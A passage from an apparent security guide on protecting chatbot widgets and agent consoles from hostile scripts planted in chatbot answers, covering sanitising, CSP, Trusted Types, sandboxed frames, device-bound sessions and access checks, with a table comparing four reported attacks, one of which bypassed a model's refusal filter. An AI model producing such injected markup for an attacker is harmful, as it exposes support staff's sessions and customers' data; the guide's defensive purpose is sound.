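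Safari still lacks the Sanitizer API. In December 2025, Lee filed *Implement Sanitizer API*, a request to add it to WebKit, Safari's engine. Nearly all browsers on iPhones also use WebKit, so a shop's widget can't depend on the API's `setHTML` method alone. Larkfield could require its support agents, but not Ines, to use a browser that supports it.

If a developer uses `setHTML` where it exists and falls back to `innerHTML` everywhere else, Safari users get no protection, and tests in Chrome will not reveal the problem. The fallback should be a maintained sanitising library or plain text.

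### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage when a sanitiser fails. The server sends the policy with the page, and the browser enforces it. A policy for Tom's console might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'nonce-f3a91c07d2';
  style-src 'self';
  img-src 'self';
  connect-src 'self';
  form-action 'self';
  base-uri 'none'
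```

- `default-src 'none'` blocks every kind of resource that has no line of its own, such as fonts and frames.
- `script-src 'nonce-f3a91c07d2'` allows only scripts that carry this nonce, a random value that the server generates anew each time it sends the page. (Real nonces are longer.) The attacker can't put the right value into an answer, because the server generates it only when Tom loads the console.
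- `style-src 'self'` and `img-src 'self'` allow stylesheets and images only from the console's own origin. The image rule also blocks the pictures that can leak an order number without a script.
- `connect-src 'self'` keeps scripts from contacting other servers in the background.
- `form-action 'self'` stops forms on the page from sending what Tom types to another site.
- `base-uri 'none'` stops injected markup from changing the address that the browser uses to complete the page's shortened addresses.

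This policy would have stopped the script in Lena's image from running, because an event attribute can't carry a nonce. It also blocks scripts in the addresses of links and frames. Quarkslab says its testers could inject JavaScript because the site lacked a proper policy, and Positive Security found no policy on the bank's page. Both sites also made the more basic mistake of not encoding the answers.

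Many real policies are much weaker than this one. Adding `'unsafe-inline'` to a policy without a nonce allows scripts written directly into the page, including those in a chatbot's answer. Replacing the nonce with `https:` lets the page load script files from any HTTPS server, including the attacker's.

A list of trusted companies is better, but it can fail when one of them hosts something an attacker can influence, as YouTube did in Parameter's attack on ChatGPT. `img-src` also shouldn't include a whole cloud storage provider where anyone can rent space, because an attacker could rent some and read the requests sent there.

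Website owners often lengthen these lists when they install a widget, because the vendor asks them to allow its addresses. They should add exactly those addresses, and prefer a nonce if the vendor supports one.

Even a strict policy has gaps:

- Software already on the page can turn harmless-looking attributes into actions, as HTMX does. The browser allows this because the software itself has permission to run.
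- A policy covers only the page that a server sends it with. A strict policy on Larkfield's shop does nothing for the vendor's console.
- No line in the policy controls where a script sends Tom's browser next. A script that does get to run can open a page on another server and put data in its address.

CSP also can't stop a script acting under Tom's login from posting the stolen data as a reply in the attacker's own support conversation. The request would go to the console's own server, which the policy has to allow for Tom to work. CSP therefore makes it harder for data to leave but doesn't fully prevent it.

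Mozilla started work on Content Security Policy (CSP) in 2009 and now says that too few sites adopted it, because existing sites needed major changes and continuous expert review. A report-only policy makes the changes easier. The browser reports what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, so a developer can find the console's own inline scripts and move them into files before enforcing the policy.

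### Trusted Types

A large console may contain hundreds of places where code puts text into the page, and one forgotten `innerHTML` is enough for the attack. Trusted Types makes the browser look for these places. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, a developer writes a policy containing the function that makes text safe, for instance by calling a sanitiser. The site then adds two lines to its CSP:

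```
require-trusted-types-for 'script';
trusted-types chat-messages
```

The first line makes the browser raise an error when code passes a plain string to `innerHTML` or a similar function. The browser accepts only an object that the developer's policy has produced. The second line names the policies that code on the page may create, so another script can't add a more permissive one.

This closes a gap in CSP, which on its own doesn't check what a script writes into the page. URIports' *Beyond script-src* slightly overstates the gap by saying that CSP has no control over what a running script does with data, since `connect-src` restricts where a script can send it. Website Spec describes a similar limit of nonces, which can block a new script but not the misuse of code that the page already trusts.

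Trusted Types doesn't include a sanitiser. The browser will accept a policy that returns its input unchanged, which gives no protection, so someone has to review the policy. However, the reviewer can check one function instead of hundreds of insertions. Mozilla suggests combining the two new features by allowing `setHTML` and blocking the unsafe ways of inserting HTML, which a site can often do without writing a complicated policy.

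The rule also applies to every script on the page, including a vendor's. If Larkfield turned it on while the chat widget still passed strings to `innerHTML`, the chat would stop working. MDN describes a default policy that handles such strings during the changeover. The vendor can prevent this problem for its customers by supporting Trusted Types and publishing its policy's name.

Trusted Types has no effect on HTML that the server writes into a page before sending it. If the console's server inserts saved conversations that way, the browser parses them as ordinary page markup, so the server has to encode or sanitise them first.

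### A frame that can't run scripts

The third condition is that the code runs where it can reach a valuable session. HttpOnly keeps a script from reading Tom's cookie, but the script can still use his session. Displaying the conversation in a separate frame can protect both the cookie and the session.

A frame on another origin prevents scripts inside it from accessing the console's cookies, storage and pages. If the vendor adds the `sandbox` attribute without exceptions, the browser blocks scripts, form submissions and pop-ups in the frame and gives the content an origin that matches no other. The text of a conversation needs no scripts, so a vendor could display every answer this way.

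Developers usually have to add an exception or two to the sandbox. For example, links that open a new tab don't work unless the frame allows pop-ups. Combining `allow-scripts` with `allow-same-origin` is dangerous if the vendor serves the frame from the console's own origin, because a script inside the frame can reach the console's page and remove the sandbox.

Both ChatGPT flaws of 2026 began in a restricted frame that had to allow scripts because it was built to run small web pages. Displaying support messages in a frame that blocks scripts avoids most of this risk.

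A frame that blocks scripts makes the console more awkward to build, because the frame can't report its own height, and search and copying may behave differently across frames. Images and fake login links still work unless the vendor restricts them too.

### Making a stolen cookie expire quickly

If a script does send out Tom's cookie, device-bound session credentials can reduce what it is worth. The technique ties the session to a key in the computer's security hardware. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, describes the steps:

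1. Tom logs in. The server's response asks his browser to register a device-bound session.
2. The browser creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in the hardware and sends the public one to the server.
3. The server issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes, for instance five.
4. When the cookie expires, the browser pauses the next request. The server sends a random challenge, and the browser signs it with the private key.
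5. The server checks the signature against the public key and issues a new short-lived cookie.

With Device Bound Session Credentials, an attacker who copies the cookie can use it until it expires but can't renew it. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Google saw a "significant reduction" in session theft for protected sessions, but gives no figure.

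That result concerns malware on people's computers and may not carry over to a support chat. Criminals often bundle and sell the cookies that malware steals, so many would expire before anyone used them. Someone who attacks Larkfield's chat asks for a human and waits, so they know roughly when Tom's cookie will arrive. They can use it at once, and five minutes is enough to download many conversations.

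The technique also doesn't stop a script from acting inside Tom's open console, because his browser renews the cookie as usual. The draft standard, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), makes a similar exception for an attacker present on the device. Without HttpOnly, the script could also copy each new cookie as it arrives.

A website has to build the registration and renewal steps itself, and may do so badly. If the server also keeps a long-lived login cookie, Chrome sometimes falls back to it, for example when the renewal address is unreachable, according to Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. If the server accepts that cookie without the short-lived one, an attacker could steal and use it instead. *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two problems Helme found at his company, Report URI, that turned protected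 sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work.

Browser support is uneven. The table combines version numbers from URIports, Mozilla, web.dev and Delitz, who last checked device-bound sessions on October 3, 2026.

| Feature | Chrome | Edge | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Types | 83 | 83 | 148 | 26 |
| Sanitizer API | 146 | 146 | 148 | No |
| Device-bound sessions | 146 on Windows, gradually from 147 on Macs | 147 | No, and Mozilla's position is negative | None announced |

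Helme points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that browsers without device-bound sessions ignore the server's offer and continue with an ordinary cookie. A vendor can therefore turn the feature on without locking anyone out, but Firefox users get no benefit from it.

### Asking for the login again

A server can require a second factor before a sensitive action, even in a valid session. In a mailing-list discussion of device-bound sessions, Walton (2025) asked why a site wouldn't simply do this for something like a money transfer. This defence works against a script in the open page as well as against a stolen cookie, and it was the only one left at the bank.

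At Larkfield, the check would make sense before Tom changes his email address, creates an account, exports many conversations or approves a large refund. It can't protect the conversations he reads all day, because nobody would put up with entering a code for each one.

A script in the console can copy a password that Tom types into the same page, or show him a false prompt. A security key resists both tricks better than a password does. The script could also change the refund amount just before Tom confirms it, so he needs to see the amount somewhere the script can't alter, such as his phone.

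### Who may open a conversation

A server would have to keep the harmful answer from everyone except the attacker to remove the fifth condition. It can keep the answer from other customers by checking, on every request for a conversation, that the logged-in person owns the conversation or has permission to read it, and refusing the request otherwise. Long random addresses help but don't replace this check, because people forward links.

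Quarkslab recommends such a check for its customer. It would have kept ordinary users from opening the testers' conversation, but it might not have stopped an administrator whose job includes reviewing flagged conversations.

Tom would pass too. Because the handoff exists to let him read what strangers have written, Larkfield can't remove this condition for support agents. Larkfield can limit each agent to the conversations and functions they need, which reduces what an attacker gains.

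### The four cases compared

The table shows how each defence would have affected the attacks as the researchers described them, if the site had set it up properly on every page involved. "Stopped" means the hostile script would not have run or could not have reached the session, and "limited" means the attacker would have gained less or had to work harder.

| Defence | Lenovo | Quarkslab's customer | Business bank | DeepSeek |
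|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed characters in input | Would have limited | Would have limited | No help against the transfers | No help |
| Filter or refusal in the model | Unknown | Unknown | Present, but bypassed | Unknown |
| Encoding or sound sanitising | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped |
| Strict CSP with a nonce | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped |
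| Trusted Types with a sanitiser | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Would have stopped |
| Scriptless sandboxed frame | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped | Would have stopped |
| HttpOnly on the login cookie | Would have limited | Would have limited | No help | No help |
| Device-bound session | Would have limited | Would have limited | No help | No help |
| Second factor for sensitive actions | Unknown | Would have limited | Present, and limited the damage | Unknown |
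| Ownership check | No help | Would have limited | No help | No help |

The entries for Trusted Types depend on whether a script or the server put the answer into the page. At DeepSeek, the code ran as the answer appeared, which suggests that a script inserted the answer. The other accounts don't include this detail, at least for the page where the second person would have opened the conversation.

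HttpOnly cookies and device-bound sessions do not stop the attack on the bank because the script used the customer's session from inside the page. At DeepSeek, the login token was in browser storage, which neither defence protects. The entries for Lenovo are also based on the assumption that the support agent's browser ran the code, which Cybernews did not document.

Three defences would have worked in all four cases, all by changing how the page treats the answer. Sanitising or encoding should come first, because it also works in browsers and email programs where the others may not apply. A strict CSP is the best second layer, since a single bug is unlikely to defeat both.

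### The vendor's work and the website owner's

Larkfield cannot fix the vendor's console. The vendor has to make answers safe in both the widget and the console, protect Tom's login, send a strict CSP with the console's pages and check who may open each conversation. The vendor also decides whether the widget runs in the shop's page or in a frame on another origin. When it fixes a flaw in the widget, it should check the console for the same flaw and tell its customers whether the console was affected.

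Larkfield is responsible for its own pages. It sets HttpOnly on the shop's login cookie, keeps its CSP narrow, and decides what the chatbot can read, including customers' reviews, and how much each support agent can see. If Larkfield's developers fetch the chatbot's replies and display them with their own code, they are responsible for rendering them safely, even if the replies come from a large vendor.

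When a chatbot is a WordPress plugin, its makers write the fix, but the site owner's server runs the code and often hosts the page where an administrator reads the saved chats. The owner therefore has to install updates promptly and should confirm that an update fixed the problem.

Before buying a widget, an owner can ask the vendor which code sanitises the chatbot's answers, whether the console uses the same code, what origin the conversation runs on, and whether scripts can read a support agent's login token. A general assurance that the chatbot has guardrails doesn't cover any of these points.

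### A harmless test

An owner can check much of this without any attack code, using their own site and two test accounts. If the vendor hosts the console, its rules on testing apply. The test uses a fragment that only displays a word:

`<b steel="yes">kettle</b>`

The attribute `steel` is invented and does nothing. A sanitiser that works from a list of allowed attributes will remove it.

1. Open the chat as a visitor and ask the chatbot to include the fragment in its answer exactly as written. Look at the chatbot's answer, not at the message you typed, because the page may treat them differently.
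2. If the answer shows the angle brackets, the page has probably encoded it. If it shows **kettle** in bold, right-click the word and choose "Inspect". Bold type alone is fine, but if `steel="yes"` is still there, the page probably inserts HTML without a proper sanitiser.
3. Ask for a human, and open the conversation in the agent console with a test account. Check the answer again, reload the page and check once more. Then look at the ticket list, any summary, the emailed transcript and an exported file.
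4. In the browser's developer tools, look at the list of cookies and see whether the console's login cookie has HttpOnly. The network panel shows whether the page came with a Content Security Policy.
5. Copy the conversation's address and open it from the second test account, one that should have no access to it. The server should refuse.

The model may refuse the request, or it may present the fragment as a code sample, which makes the brackets appear whether or not the page is safe. Trying a few times or rewording the request may help. The vendor can check the page without relying on the model by putting the fragment directly into a saved answer on a test system.

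A good result doesn't rule out a subtle bug in the sanitiser. But if the invented attribute survives on any screen, the owner can report it to the vendor with sufficient evidence by sending the fragment, the name of that screen and a screenshot of the inspected word.
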